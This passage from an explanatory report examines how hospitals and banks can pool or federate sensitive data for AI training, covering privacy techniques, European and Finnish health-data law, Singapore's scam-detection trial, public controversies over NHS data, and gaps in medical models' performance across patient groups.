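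The protection depends on how many hospitals take part honestly. With only two, each can subtract its own value from the total to find the other's. With three, two can pool their values to find the third's. The total and the finished model can also leak information. Because the coordinator cannot inspect individual updates, it has more trouble spotting a corrupted one.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy addresses what the total and the finished model reveal. It limits how much any one person's record can change the result. A training method *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one person's record and any set of results *S*,

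Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less the result depends on any one person. The parameter δ (delta) allows a small departure from the limit set by ε and is usually well below one divided by the number of records.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient was in the training data. The table shows how confident the attacker could become after studying the model, if we ignore δ.

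| ε | Largest ratio of probabilities, *e*^ε | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and actual attacks are usually much less successful. Each training round can reveal more about the records, so ε has to account for all the rounds together. It must also cover all of a patient's records. If the guarantee covers one scan and a patient has ten, the ε for that patient is up to ten times as large.

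Software that trains a model this way limits how far any one record can move the parameters, then adds random noise to the total. The noise interferes most with learning from rare cases. Suppose it is typically 20 times the most that one patient can contribute. If 5,000 patients with a common disease each push a parameter as far as allowed in the same direction, the noise is 0.4% of their combined effect. If only ten patients have a rare disease, the noise is twice their combined effect.

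*Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024) measured how much accuracy the noise removes, using 193,311 real chest X-rays. With an ε of about 8, average AUC fell from roughly 0.90 to 0.87, and accuracy appeared to fall more for difficult diagnoses. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2021) found much larger losses on X-rays and intensive-care records, and the largest groups of patients had a disproportionate influence on predictions. The noise can therefore keep a model from learning from the rare cases that led the hospitals to collaborate.

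Some researchers accept a much weaker privacy guarantee. Hoang had each simulated partner add noise to its update before sending it, and tried values of ε from 100 to 2,000. Even at 100, *e*^ε has 44 digits, so the formal limit provides no meaningful protection. Models still trained poorly at the lower values when the amount of noise was fixed. Adjusting the noise during training raised accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, to as much as 80.4%, though on a test set of only 100 scans.

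A weak guarantee may still be useful in practice. *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) found that noise with a very large ε could stop reconstruction attacks with almost no loss of accuracy, and concluded that using none is negligent. This is a good reason to add a little noise as a precaution, but it does not show that the noise would prevent membership inference, which requires much less information than rebuilding an image.

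Secure aggregation reduces the noise needed to protect each hospital's update. Without it, five hospitals that do not trust the coordinator must each add enough noise to protect their own update, and the total then contains √5, or about 2.2, times as much noise as one hospital added. Secure aggregation shows the coordinator only the total, so each hospital can add a smaller share of noise, as long as the shares together are enough to protect every update.

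### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it cannot read. In the simplest kind, the coordinator combines the hospitals' encrypted updates into an encrypted total that only the hospitals can decrypt. Galtier and Meadon describe Owkin's software as working in roughly this way, so that the company cannot read the models it averages.

*BatchCrypt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) found that encryption took up most of the training time in federated learning between organisations and increased the data sent about a hundredfold. By packing many parameters into each encrypted number, the researchers made training 23 to 93 times faster, with an accuracy loss below 1%. Encrypted averaging is therefore practical for many projects. Encrypting the entire training process, so that an outside computer could train a model on records it cannot decrypt,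 remains far too slow for most large neural networks.

Encryption protects the calculation but not its result. Once the partners decrypt the shared model, it can leak as much as any other.

### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read what is inside. Before sending anything, a hospital can request a signed statement from the chip showing which program is running there. Partners could use such a chip to average model updates, or to pool encrypted records that only the training program can decrypt.

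Computing on protected processors is much faster than homomorphic encryption because the chip works on unencrypted numbers. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most queries to language models on protected Nvidia processors, although training across several machines can slow down more.

Partners have to trust the manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors by connecting a device costing less than $1,000 to the memory. The attack requires someone to open the computer, so a locked data centre offers some defence. But a hospital that relies on the chip because it does not trust the data centre's operator gets less protection than it expected.

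### Sharing artificial patients

Each hospital could train a generator on its own records and share the synthetic data, instead of training a model jointly with the others. Partners could pool the synthetic records and use them with any software, without coordinating each round of training.

A synthetic data generator can memorise people's records, especially unusual ones. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, tested several generators on data that included hospital records. Some people were still easy to identify as members of the original data, and it was hard to predict which people these would be. Generators with differential privacy protected them better but lost useful patterns. Synthetic data offered no better balance between privacy and usefulness than older anonymisation methods.

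Suppose five of a hospital's 10,000 patients have a rare reaction to a drug. If a program that generates artificial patient records reproduces the reaction in detail, its output may describe those five people. If it blurs individual details, it may leave the reaction out. A million artificial records could include 500 with the reaction, but all 500 would derive from the same five patients. A model trained on them would appear to be based on far more evidence than it is.

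Synthetic data are still useful for writing and testing software before a project gets access to real records. Hospitals that train a clinical model on synthetic data need to test it on real patients.

### Are model updates personal data?

Suppose the five European hospitals with head scans switch from pooling the scans to federated learning. Whether the GDPR covers the model updates they send depends on whether someone could use those updates to learn about an identifiable patient.

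The European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion on AI models, discussed earlier, calls for a case-by-case assessment of whether a finished model is anonymous. The EDPS takes the same approach to the updates exchanged during training, and advises against assuming that they are anonymous. It describes its report as factual rather than a policy position, but the hospitals would still be wise to test whether their updates are anonymous before treating them that way.

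Under the draft anonymisation guidelines, data can safely count as anonymous if they contain no unique individual record, cannot be linked to other data about the same person and support no specific, meaningful inference about anyone. Updates to a large model have no rows to isolate, so inference will usually be the hardest test. One way to apply it is to ask whether an inference about a patient would still work if the hospital had left out that patient's record. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison, so a small ε is strong evidence that the updates pass. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, cautions in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) that adding noise does not automatically make a result anonymous.

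Several details of the guidelines create difficulties for federations. A technique counts as successful if it identifies even one person in a large dataset. The hospitals must consider possible attacks by rogue employees and criminals as well as by their partners. The EDPB also says that a contractual ban on identifying people does not count as a legal prohibition, although it can support technical protections. This is a practical problem because Kuo and colleagues' interviewees relied more on contracts than on cryptography. The EDPB accepted comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, so the final version may differ.

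### Who is the controller?

Galtier and Meadon argue that federated learning "enables compliance" with the GDPR. In their account, each hospital deals only with Owkin, which acts as its processor, so the hospitals are not joint controllers and need no contract with one another. They add that sites do not always have to carry out a formal risk assessment.

This would remove much of the negotiation that delays pooling, but it is doubtful for hospitals that design a project together. The EU's Court of Justice has held that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data. If the five hospitals agree on which model to train, which scans to use and how, they look like joint controllers even though none sees another's scans. They would have a stronger case that they are not joint controllers if each independently bought a service that a company had designed.

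Even on Galtier and Meadon's account, each hospital needs a contract with its processor under Article 28. The processor role also makes it harder to argue that Owkin receives only anonymous data. Under the draft guidelines, a company that processes data on a hospital's behalf must judge whether the data are personal from the point of view of the hospital, which has the original records. A coordinator that decides its own purposes can judge this from its own point of view, but it becomes a controller if the updates turn out to be personal data.

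In its draft guidelines on scientific research, published in April 2026, the EDPB says that organisations that process research data together must assess and document how they divide responsibility. The guidelines do not settle the question for every federation.

### What federation changes in law

Training a model inside a hospital still uses patients' data, so each of the five hospitals needs the same legal grounds as it would for pooling and must still inform its patients. The EDPS says that local training requires a valid legal basis, transparency and security. The ICO says that such technologies are "not a silver bullet" and that the processing must still be lawful and fair. It also advises organisations to assess whether outsiders could learn about people from the updates, and to add other protections if so.

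Federation can still make an otherwise unlawful project lawful. If the updates are anonymous, the two German hospitals could take part even though German law generally does not let them share records for research without consent. The Boston hospital could also join without triggering the GDPR's transfer rules. Hogan Lovells' *AI and federated learning* lists reduced exposure to those rules among the benefits, but warns that local models may still contain personal data.

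Sending only model updates also helps with rules that depend on judgement, because a hospital can more easily show that it shares no more than it needs to. CIPL (2026), an industry-backed think tank, welcomed the draft research guidelines' recognition of privacy-enhancing technologies, including federated databases and synthetic data, as possible safeguards for research. A safeguard makes a project easier to justify, but the project still needs a legal basis.

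Similarly, in the United States, research on identifiable records inside each hospital still needs one of the routes that HIPAA permits. Banks whose training labels come from suspicion reports would also have to ensure that neither the updates nor the finished model could reveal that a report exists.

### What is in real use

The clearest large-scale success is on phones. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google had deployed more than twenty keyboard models trained with federated learning and differential privacy, two of them also trained with secure aggregation. Google could add enough noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee because it had millions of phones to average over. A federation of ten hospitals has data from far fewer people, which makes each patient's contribution harder to mask.

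In commercial research, drug companies have gone furthest in training models across organisations. MELLODDY, a project that Owkin coordinated from 2019 to 2022, trained models across ten competing companies to predict how molecules behave. Galtier and Meadon report that every company's predictions improved. The project's own paper, *MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues, 2023), describes a dataset of more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules. It reports larger gains in predicting safety and how the body handles a drug, and diminishing returns as the data grew. Measurements on molecules are not personal data, so the companies avoided most of the legal questions that hospitals face. In September 2025 the drug company Eli Lilly launched TuneLab, which lets smaller biotechnology firms use its models and improve them through federated learning.

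Hospitals mostly use federated learning for research. *Federated machine learning in healthcare* (Teo, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 612 studies and found that only 5.2% involved real-life applications. Most of the rest were proofs of concept. Larger permanent networks have begun to appear. In October 2025 an alliance of four American cancer centres announced a federated platform covering more than a million patients, with eight initial research projects.

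Kuo and colleagues classed the work of 11 of their 21 interviewees as in production and that of the other ten as proofs of concept. The work was in production for six of the nine interviewees in healthcare and one of the three in finance. They chose people with experience of such projects, so these proportions are weak evidence of adoption in hospitals and banks in general, which they describe as limited.

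In finance, there are more trials of federated training than working systems. Swift's trial with 13 institutions and the fraud study with researchers from three large banks both used artificial transactions. Even with a working system, a bank could not follow money into an account at another bank, which may be why federated training alone did comparatively poorly in Project Aurora's simulation.

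## What happens when governments order or host the pooling?

Federated learning works only if organisations agree to take part. A government can instead order them to supply data, or host a pool that no competitor controls. The European Union has chosen to order organisations to supply health records, and Singapore is testing a government-hosted pool for payments.

### Who must supply health data in Europe

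The European Health Data Space (EHDS) is a system for sharing health records across the EU. The EU adopted the regulation behind it in February 2025. From 26 March 2029, the rules on secondary use will require organisations that hold electronic health data to supply them for any project with an official permit.

These "health data holders", as defined in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025), include hospitals, bodies that reimburse care, research organisations, and companies that make health products or wellness apps. Individuals and very small businesses are exempt unless their country decides otherwise, so some family doctors may not have to take part. The data include patient records, insurance claims, disease registries and readings from medical devices. A company cannot refuse simply by claiming trade secrets. It must identify the parts that need protection, and the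 authority that issues permits decides how to protect them. If no measure would be enough, the authority must refuse access.

The regulation also changes a hospital's incentives. Under the GDPR alone, a hospital risks a fine for pooling data unlawfully but no penalty for refusing to pool. Under the regulation, a hospital that withholds data to obstruct their use, or misses its deadline, can face a penalty for each day of delay. A hospital that breaches its duties as a data holder can also be fined up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether public bodies can be fined in this way, so the deterrent may be weaker for public hospitals.

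### What users may do with the data

Universities, companies and individuals can apply for a permit from a health data access body, a public authority that each country must designate. The permitted purposes include research, teaching and improving care, but only public bodies may use the data for policymaking and official statistics. Research expressly includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms" and developing products, as long as the research contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care. A company that plans to sell its model therefore has a clearer route than under the GDPR, which does not define research.

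Users may not use the data to make decisions that harm people. The regulation specifically bans using it to decide on job offers, set insurance premiums or change loan conditions, as well as for advertising. A user who breaks these rules, removes personal data or tries to identify a patient risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover.

### How long the head scans would take to arrive

Suppose a university wants the scans from the five hospitals in Germany, France and Italy. It submits one application, which goes automatically to the access bodies in all three countries. The application must explain who would see the scans, what benefit the university expects, how much computing power it needs and why anonymous data would not be enough. Each access body then decides for itself. It may recognise another country's permit but does not have to, so the university could get the French scans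 but not the Italian ones.

| Step | Normal limit | Limit with extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Access body decides on a complete application | 3 months | 6 months |
| Hospitals send the data to the access body | 3 months | 6 months |
| Access body makes the data available | 2 months | 2 months, unless it sets a longer period |
| **Total** | **8 months** | **14 months** |

The university may also have to pay a fee proportional to the cost of providing the data. Eight months is slow, but the 43 American veterans' clinics described earlier took 19 months to deal with one low-risk study.

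Named researchers would work on the scans in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system that logs what they do, rather than on the university's own computers. The access body or a trusted third party would hold the key to the patients' codes. Researchers may download only non-personal data, and the access body must check what they take out. A trained model could therefore leave only if it was anonymous, so the European Data Protection Board's test of whether someone could extract personal data from it would apply again. The scans must be deleted from the environment within six months of the permit's expiry.

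### Opting out, and the timetable to 2031

Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can opt back in later. An opt-out does not affect permits that an access body has already issued, so the records of a patient who objects in June may remain in a project approved in May. Countries may also let public bodies, and others doing public-health work for them, use opted-out records if they cannot get the data another way.

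The regulation starts to apply in March 2027. Secondary use of patient records, claims and registries begins in March 2029, and genomes, clinical trials and research cohorts follow in March 2031. Countries outside the EU cannot join the network until 2035.

In 2026 officials were still working out the details. The European Commission published draft technical rules for the cross-border network on 1 September and took comments until the end of the month (Europalov, *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU*, 2026). The EU-funded project TEHDAS2 has been writing guidance for the access bodies. Becaris Publishing's *TEHDAS2 launches final consultation round EHDS secondary use guidance* reports that seven of its drafts were open for comment until late June, and EP PerMed lists a guide to opt-outs among the project's results. *Guideline for Health Data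 Access Bodies on the procedures and formats* (Juuti, Amorim and colleagues, 2026) covers how the bodies should give access. Juuti works for Findata, a Finnish authority that already does this job.

### What happened in Finland

Finland passed its own law on secondary use in 2019 and set up Findata to issue permits for projects that combine data from several organisations. ICT&health's *Finnish success formula for secure data sharing in healthcare* describes the system as an inspiration for the EHDS and praises its clear rules and central approach, but says waits can be long.

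According to the University of Eastern Finland's *Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data*, researchers should allow at least 6 to 12 months before starting their analysis. A permit costs €800 to €3,000, and Findata charges €115 an hour to prepare the data. Findata's own service has no high-performance computing and cannot combine records with research collections of scans or genomes, so it would not suit the five-hospital project. Researchers can use other approved environments, some of them free to Finnish universities. For product development, unlike research, the law allows only aggregated statistics, which makes it stricter than the EHDS.

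In *European health regulations reduce registry-based research*, Brück, Sanmark and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the law's effect by counting the permits that Finnish university hospitals granted for research on existing records. At the four hospitals with data from before the law, the earlier trend pointed to about 587 new permits in 2023. The hospitals granted 234, and Findata granted the equivalent of about 78 more, leaving a shortfall of 47%. Permits for other kinds of medical research showed no matching drop.

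That figure probably overstates the loss, because the calculation counted each Findata permit once, though these permits covered 2.2 to 2.6 hospitals on average. If each Findata permit replaced that many hospital permits, the shortfall would be 26% to 31%. Brück and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may also have responded to the paperwork by applying for fewer, larger projects. Still, they cite a 2021 survey of 430 doctors in which 79% found the permit process more complex than before, and 42% had not started a study because of such problems.

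*Structural challenges in accessing and using big data in health care*, a case study in palliative care, found that delays and high costs narrowed the research and put time-limited projects at risk.

Finland has begun to loosen its rules. Since January 2026, the law no longer covers register data for clinical trials, according to Fimea's *Amendments to the Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social* (2025). Researchers can also apply to each organisation separately instead of through Findata. The law firm Dittmar & Indrenius notes that no secure environment outside Finland had met the old requirements, which hindered international projects that needed Finnish data. The new rules allow other environments for specific reasons.

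These changes may not be enough for AI. Sitra's *Fragmented health data and expertise must be unified* (2026) presents a report that the health ministry requested from Sitra, a public innovation fund. The report says data silos and rigid permits still hold back AI, and it proposes a single national permit authority and a secure route to the country's supercomputer. Even if the law stops hospitals from refusing to supply data, researchers can still end up with fewer projects if permits are slow and the approved computers are too weak.

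### Five banks' payments in Singapore

Singapore has started with a trial. In May 2026 its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS, 2026), announced that it was combining past transactions from five banks to train and test models that detect scams. The police and the government's technology agency are partners. Only authorised staff can use the data, in a monitored environment, and the partners will delete everything when the trial ends.

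The trial uses hashed account numbers, and MAS says that only the bank that contributed a number can identify it. Ordinary hashing would not stop other banks from identifying it. A model can follow money between banks only if an account has the same code in both banks' records, so the banks must use the same hashing method. Each bank could then hash every possible account number and look up the codes, as with the telephone numbers earlier. A secret key that the banks do not hold would prevent this, but MAS did not specify in its announcement whether the trial uses one. A bank may also recognise an account at another bank from the date and amount of a payment that its own customer made.

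MAS is well placed to host such a pool because it does not compete with the banks for customers. The trial goes further than section 314(b) in the United States, which protects sharing only when there is suspicion. But because the data is deleted, the trial is much more limited than the permanent monitoring that Dutch banks planned.

MAS had published no results from the trial by early December 2026, so nobody outside it can yet tell whether it works. On 18 November Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister and chairman of MAS, said the trial was still under way, as Chiang reported. MAS will begin a study in early 2027 to design a shared system, including how to govern it. *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks* (Zaidi, 2026) reported the same timetable.

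For now, the case for the pool rests on expectations. *MAS partners banking industry to tap AI, machine learning* (Soh, 2026) quoted consultants from PwC and EY who welcomed the pool, one of them because it could reveal patterns that no single bank can see. Both firms advise banks and may benefit from such projects. An executive at a finance software company suggested as a model Australia's Fintel Alliance, in which banks and authorities share intelligence. Useful results from Singapore would compare the pooled model with each bank's own model at the same number of alerts. Even then, a test on past payments could not show whether a bank would react before the money had gone.

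### The ban on information blocking

US law forbids hospitals, software developers and exchanges from unreasonably obstructing access to health records, though it does not create a central pool of them. Congress banned this obstruction, known as information blocking, in 2016, and the ban took effect in April 2021. The government can fine a developer or exchange up to $1 million per violation, and a hospital can lose most of its annual increase in Medicare payments.

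Enforcement was slow. The government could not fine developers until September 2023 and did not finalise penalties for hospitals until 2024. The health department had publicly announced no fines by September 2025, when it promised a crackdown. Most health information exchanges still reported possible blocking that year.

Stricter enforcement would do little to help model training. The ban covers identifiable records, so a hospital can decline to supply de-identified records for a training pool without violating the ban. A project that needs identifiable records must still use a route that HIPAA allows, such as a research waiver. The ban mainly helps a patient's next doctor get the patient's file.

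### Open banking

Open-banking rules give customers similar control over their payment records. Since 2018 banks in the EU have had to give a licensed company access to a customer's payment account if the customer agrees. The company may use the data only for the service the customer requested.

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a comparable rule in October 2024. Banks sued, the bureau decided to rewrite the rule, and in October 2025 a federal court barred the bureau from enforcing it in the meantime. The 2024 rule would have let a company use the data to improve the product the customer had asked for, which could include training a model. It would not have let the company sell the data or use it to advertise other products.

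Open banking can solve the problem of the loan applicant who owed £1,100 a month to other lenders. With the applicant's permission, Lender A can see those repayments in the applicant's bank account without needing anyone else's records.

A training set needs many people's records, including those of people who would never ask to share them. Suppose one bank customer in ten connects an account to the same app. If these customers are a random sample, the app has the full history of every account in a four-account laundering chain only once in 10,000 cases (0.1⁴). The true figure would probably be lower, because launderers have little reason to connect their accounts. Those who do connect may be unusually keen on budgeting or in need of a loan, so a model trained on their data could suffer from distribution shift. The app also lacks fraud labels, since a payment history does not include the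 bank's investigations.

Medical records have the same limitation. Under the EHDS, patients will be able to send their records to another doctor immediately and free of charge. That is enough for a doctor to treat one patient, but a researcher would have to persuade thousands of people, sick and healthy, to send their records.

### The Royal Free's records

Many objections to large data collections come from experience. In 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, gave Google's AI company DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that warns doctors of sudden kidney damage. Most of the patients had no such damage, and the records could include details such as HIV infections and abortions.

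In 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that the hospitals had broken the law because they had not properly informed patients and could not justify using so many records for a test. They had treated the transfer as part of each patient's care, which did not fit a product still being tested. In 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. Critics accused DeepMind of breaking a promise to keep the records separate from Google. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the records.

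In the project's defence, DeepMind did not train Streams on the records. The app used a formula that the National Health Service (NHS) had already adopted. *Evaluation of a Digitally-Enabled Care Pathway for Acute Kidney Injury Management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2019), which DeepMind staff co-wrote, reports that the share of emergency kidney cases that doctors missed fell from 12.4% to 3.3% after the hospitals introduced the app and a new response team. However, patients' kidneys were no more likely to recover.

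A useful app does not justify giving a company more records than the test needed. But the case is a better argument against private deals than against a permit system, because under the EHDS, DeepMind would have had to explain in advance why it needed the records, and the access body would have had to publish the application and the decision.

### Why NHS England paused Foresight

A secure environment does not settle every objection. Foresight, a larger NHS project, is an AI model that predicts what will happen next in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London were testing it after training on de-identified records of 57 million people in England, but the project was paused over a concern about GP data, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*.

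Family doctors (GPs) had supplied some of the data for research on Covid-19. Their representatives said they had not known that NHS England, which runs the health service, was using it to train an AI model (Pulse, *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*). A joint committee of two doctors' organisations wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful (Patient Safety Learning, *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*). The RCGP (2025), the GPs' professional college, said the committee also wanted NHS England to refer itself to the data protection regulator. NHS England paused the project in June 2025.

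NHS England says the training took place inside its secure environment on de-identified records, which is a good answer to the fear of a leak. But the doctors' main complaint was about the new purpose, and security measures don't show whether patients or GPs would have agreed to it. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes the aim as predicting health outcomes after the pandemic, which would tie the model to the original purpose. The GDPR's lenient treatment of research might make such reuse lawful, but GPs still have to explain it to patients who thought their records would help only with Covid.

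The government has continued to look for wider uses of the data. In November 2025 the health department planned to open pandemic records to other research, according to Mediformatica. The plan's name, "GP Data for Consented Research", suggests that it would cover people who had agreed to take part in studies. Asking for consent would largely answer the doctors' objection, but the resulting dataset would not cover 57 million people. MLex's *UK to create secure single access to national-scale health research datasets* describes a new Health Data Research Service that should give researchers a single route to NHS data from late 2026.

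Distrust can make a health service lose data it already receives. In May 2026 the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, urged GPs not to share patient data outside their practices (Tonkin, *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data*, 2026). The immediate cause was a dispute over the GPs' contract, so privacy was only part of the reason. That month, after media reports that a bill would order GPs and hospitals to share data, the BMA (2026) complained that GPs had taken no part in discussions about who would use a planned single patient record, and for what. According to Pulse, NHS England argues that the record would make care safer and faster. An order to share data can overcome doctors' resistance, but patients who distrust the system may then tell their doctors less.

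Bank customers have similar reasons to worry that their data will be used for new purposes. During the pandemic, Singapore's government said it would use data from its contact-tracing app only to trace infections, then disclosed in 2021 that the police could also obtain the data. Parliament responded by limiting police use to serious crimes. In August 2026 the home affairs ministry proposed letting the police order banks and telephone companies to share information, according to CNA's *MHA proposes giving police powers to order banks, telcos to share information* (2026). Deleting the data from the five-bank trial guards against later reuse, but a permanent system would need a lasting legal limit on reuse.

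### One large theft or many small ones

A central collection is also an attractive target for criminals. In 2024 criminals stole data on about 190 million people from Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical claims for much of the country. In Finland, a hacker stole the therapy notes of about 33,000 patients from the psychotherapy company Vastaamo and in 2020 blackmailed patients individually. Stolen therapy notes cannot be cancelled and replaced like a stolen card number. BMA's *GPs in England say progress made but Government offer is insufficient* cites reported security breaches at UK Biobank, a research collection of volunteers' health data.

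Defenders of pooling reply that none of this shows separate storage is safer. Criminals often hack hospitals, and Vastaamo was itself a data silo. A national data environment can afford better security staff than a small clinic, and it can stop researchers from taking copies of the data away.

A central pool creates a second copy of the hospitals' records, which can also be stolen. Suppose twenty hospitals each hold a million records and each has a 1% chance a year of having them all stolen. The expected loss is 200,000 records a year. Copying everything to a central pool with the same 1% chance adds another 200,000. If the pool is five times as secure, it adds only 40,000, but a single theft could expose all 20 million records at once. Copying only the data that a project needs and deleting them afterwards, as the EHDS requires, reduces both the expected loss and the worst case.

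### Who is missing after people opt out

Letting people opt out respects their wishes, but it can bias the data that remain. In 2021, when England planned to collect GP records centrally, more than a million people opted out in about a month, and the government shelved the plan.

Even a few opt-outs can bias a dataset if they are concentrated among people with a particular illness. Suppose 1% of patients have a stigmatised disease, and 20% of them opt out, compared with 4% of everyone else. Only about 4% of all records disappear, but the share of records with the disease falls from 1% to 0.83%. A model trained on the remaining records would underestimate how common the disease is. More records would not correct the error, because the same people would still be missing.

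Supporters of opt-outs answer that asking for consent can distort the data much more. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures for the Reuse of Routinely Recorded Health Data in Scientific Research* (De Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence, including a study that tried both methods. In that study, about 21% of people agreed when researchers asked for consent, while about 96% stayed in when they had to object to be left out. The remaining bias depends on who objects, and researchers cannot measure it from the records that are left. Access bodies could help by publishing opt-out rates by age, sex and region. The European Commission must evaluate the effect of opt-outs on research by March 2033, four years after secondary use begins.

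## Which patients and customers does a model from one silo fail?

Suppose 95% of a hospital's patients belong to group A and 5% to group B, and a disease is equally common in both. A model finds 90% of the cases in group A but only 60% of those in group B. Its overall recall is 88.5% (0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60%), which would please most hospitals even though the model misses four in ten cases in group B.

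Overall recall would be the same if the model found 93.2% of the cases in group A and none at all in group B. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the worst result that an average can hide:

lowest possible recall = 1 − (1 − overall recall) / *x*

Here *x* is the group's share of the cases, and a negative result means zero. One commercial chest X-ray product had an average recall of 84% in published tests, and women made up 47% of the patients. Its recall for women could therefore be as low as 66%. That figure is a lower bound, and the product may work equally well for both sexes. If a group makes up 5% of the cases, a model with an overall recall of 95% or less could miss every case in that group.

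Reporting results by group helps only if each group has enough cases. If the hospital tests the model on 200 sick patients, ten are in group B. If the model finds six of those ten, its recall is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 31% to 83%. If 20 such hospitals combined their results, they would have 200 cases from group B, and the interval for the same recall would shrink to 53–67%. Walston and colleagues calculated that a test of tuberculosis software needs about 139 cases of each sex, or about 2,800 patients if one in ten has the disease. Of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined, 14 may be too small even to compare men with women.

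### Whose records train medical models

In *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020) examined 74 studies from 2015 to 2019 that trained diagnostic models on US patients. Of the 56 studies whose patients they could locate, 22 used patients from California, 15 from Massachusetts and 14 from New York. Thirty-four states contributed no identifiable group of patients. Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020) reports that about 60% of the studies relied on those three states alone. Kaushal and colleagues did not test whether the models worked worse for patients from other states.

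Later reviews have counted different things, so they show only roughly whether this has changed. Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, reviewed 171 studies of models already in clinical use. Of the 164 that gave a location, 29% studied patients in China and 19% patients in the United States. About 5% studied patients in lower-middle-income countries, and none studied patients in low-income ones. Researchers evaluated the models on these patients, who may differ from those in the training data.

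Developers now disclose more about the patients in their data than they used to, but still not much. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) checked how often the public summaries of devices authorised in 2024 reported race or ethnicity, and compared the result with an earlier count. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* examines the reporting of race or ethnicity in published studies of clinical models.

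| What researchers examined | Share reporting patients' race or ethnicity |
|---|---|
| 692 devices authorised in the US, 1995–2023 | 3.6% |
| 168 devices authorised in the US in 2024 | 15.5% |
| 390 studies of clinical models worldwide | About 16% |
| 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products | 8% |

Even fewer studies report how well the model works for each group. Only eight of the 545 radiology studies gave both the number of patients and the results by race or ethnicity, and 77 did so for at least one of sex, age, and race or ethnicity. Walston and colleagues found no sign that newer studies do this more often.

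### How large are the gaps?

Researchers who measure a model's performance by group often find gaps, but the model does not always perform worse for groups with less training data. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* reports an AUC of 0.901 for White patients and 0.870 for Black patients, and suggests that the smaller number of Black patients in the database explains the gap. A group's share of the data cannot be the whole explanation, because the database also had fewer women than men, yet the model's AUC was 0.900 for women and 0.892 for men.

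Gaps between patient groups can also differ by diagnosis within the same set of X-rays. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes a test in which performance in recognising fluid around the lungs was about 11% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. For women, performance in recognising X-rays with no abnormality was about 7% below average.

Differences between groups are less clear in broad averages. In the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, models were right for 82.0% of White and Asian patients and 79.7% of Black and multiracial patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues inferred some patients' race from the country of the study, which would make any real gap harder to detect. The models were clearly more accurate than doctors for White and Asian patients but only matched them for Black and multiracial patients.

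Gaps between patient groups can persist when a model is used at another hospital. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* tested a model that detects weak hearts from chest scans and found a similar pattern of results by group at a second institution. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found "pronounced and systematic" biases in a leading general model across five datasets from around the world.

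Comparing a model's AUC across patient groups can mislead. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* examined two models that predict opioid problems. Both had a higher AUC for Black patients than for White patients, though the difference was significant for only one. The Black patients' risks varied more, and it is easier to rank a patient with a 60% risk above one with a 1% risk than to separate risks of 11% and 9%. When the researchers selected White patients whose risks varied as widely, their AUC rose to about the same level. A hospital should therefore also compare recall and false alarms at the threshold it uses.

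The outcome a model predicts can itself be biased. Almarie and colleagues describe a widely used US model that predicted healthcare spending as a stand-in for illness. It underestimated how ill Black patients were, because less was spent on patients with poorer access to care. Training the model on more records of the same kind would have repeated the error.

### The applicants a lender refused

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes the data contain. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites studies showing that testing a lending model only on approved applicants misstates its accuracy and fairness across all applicants.

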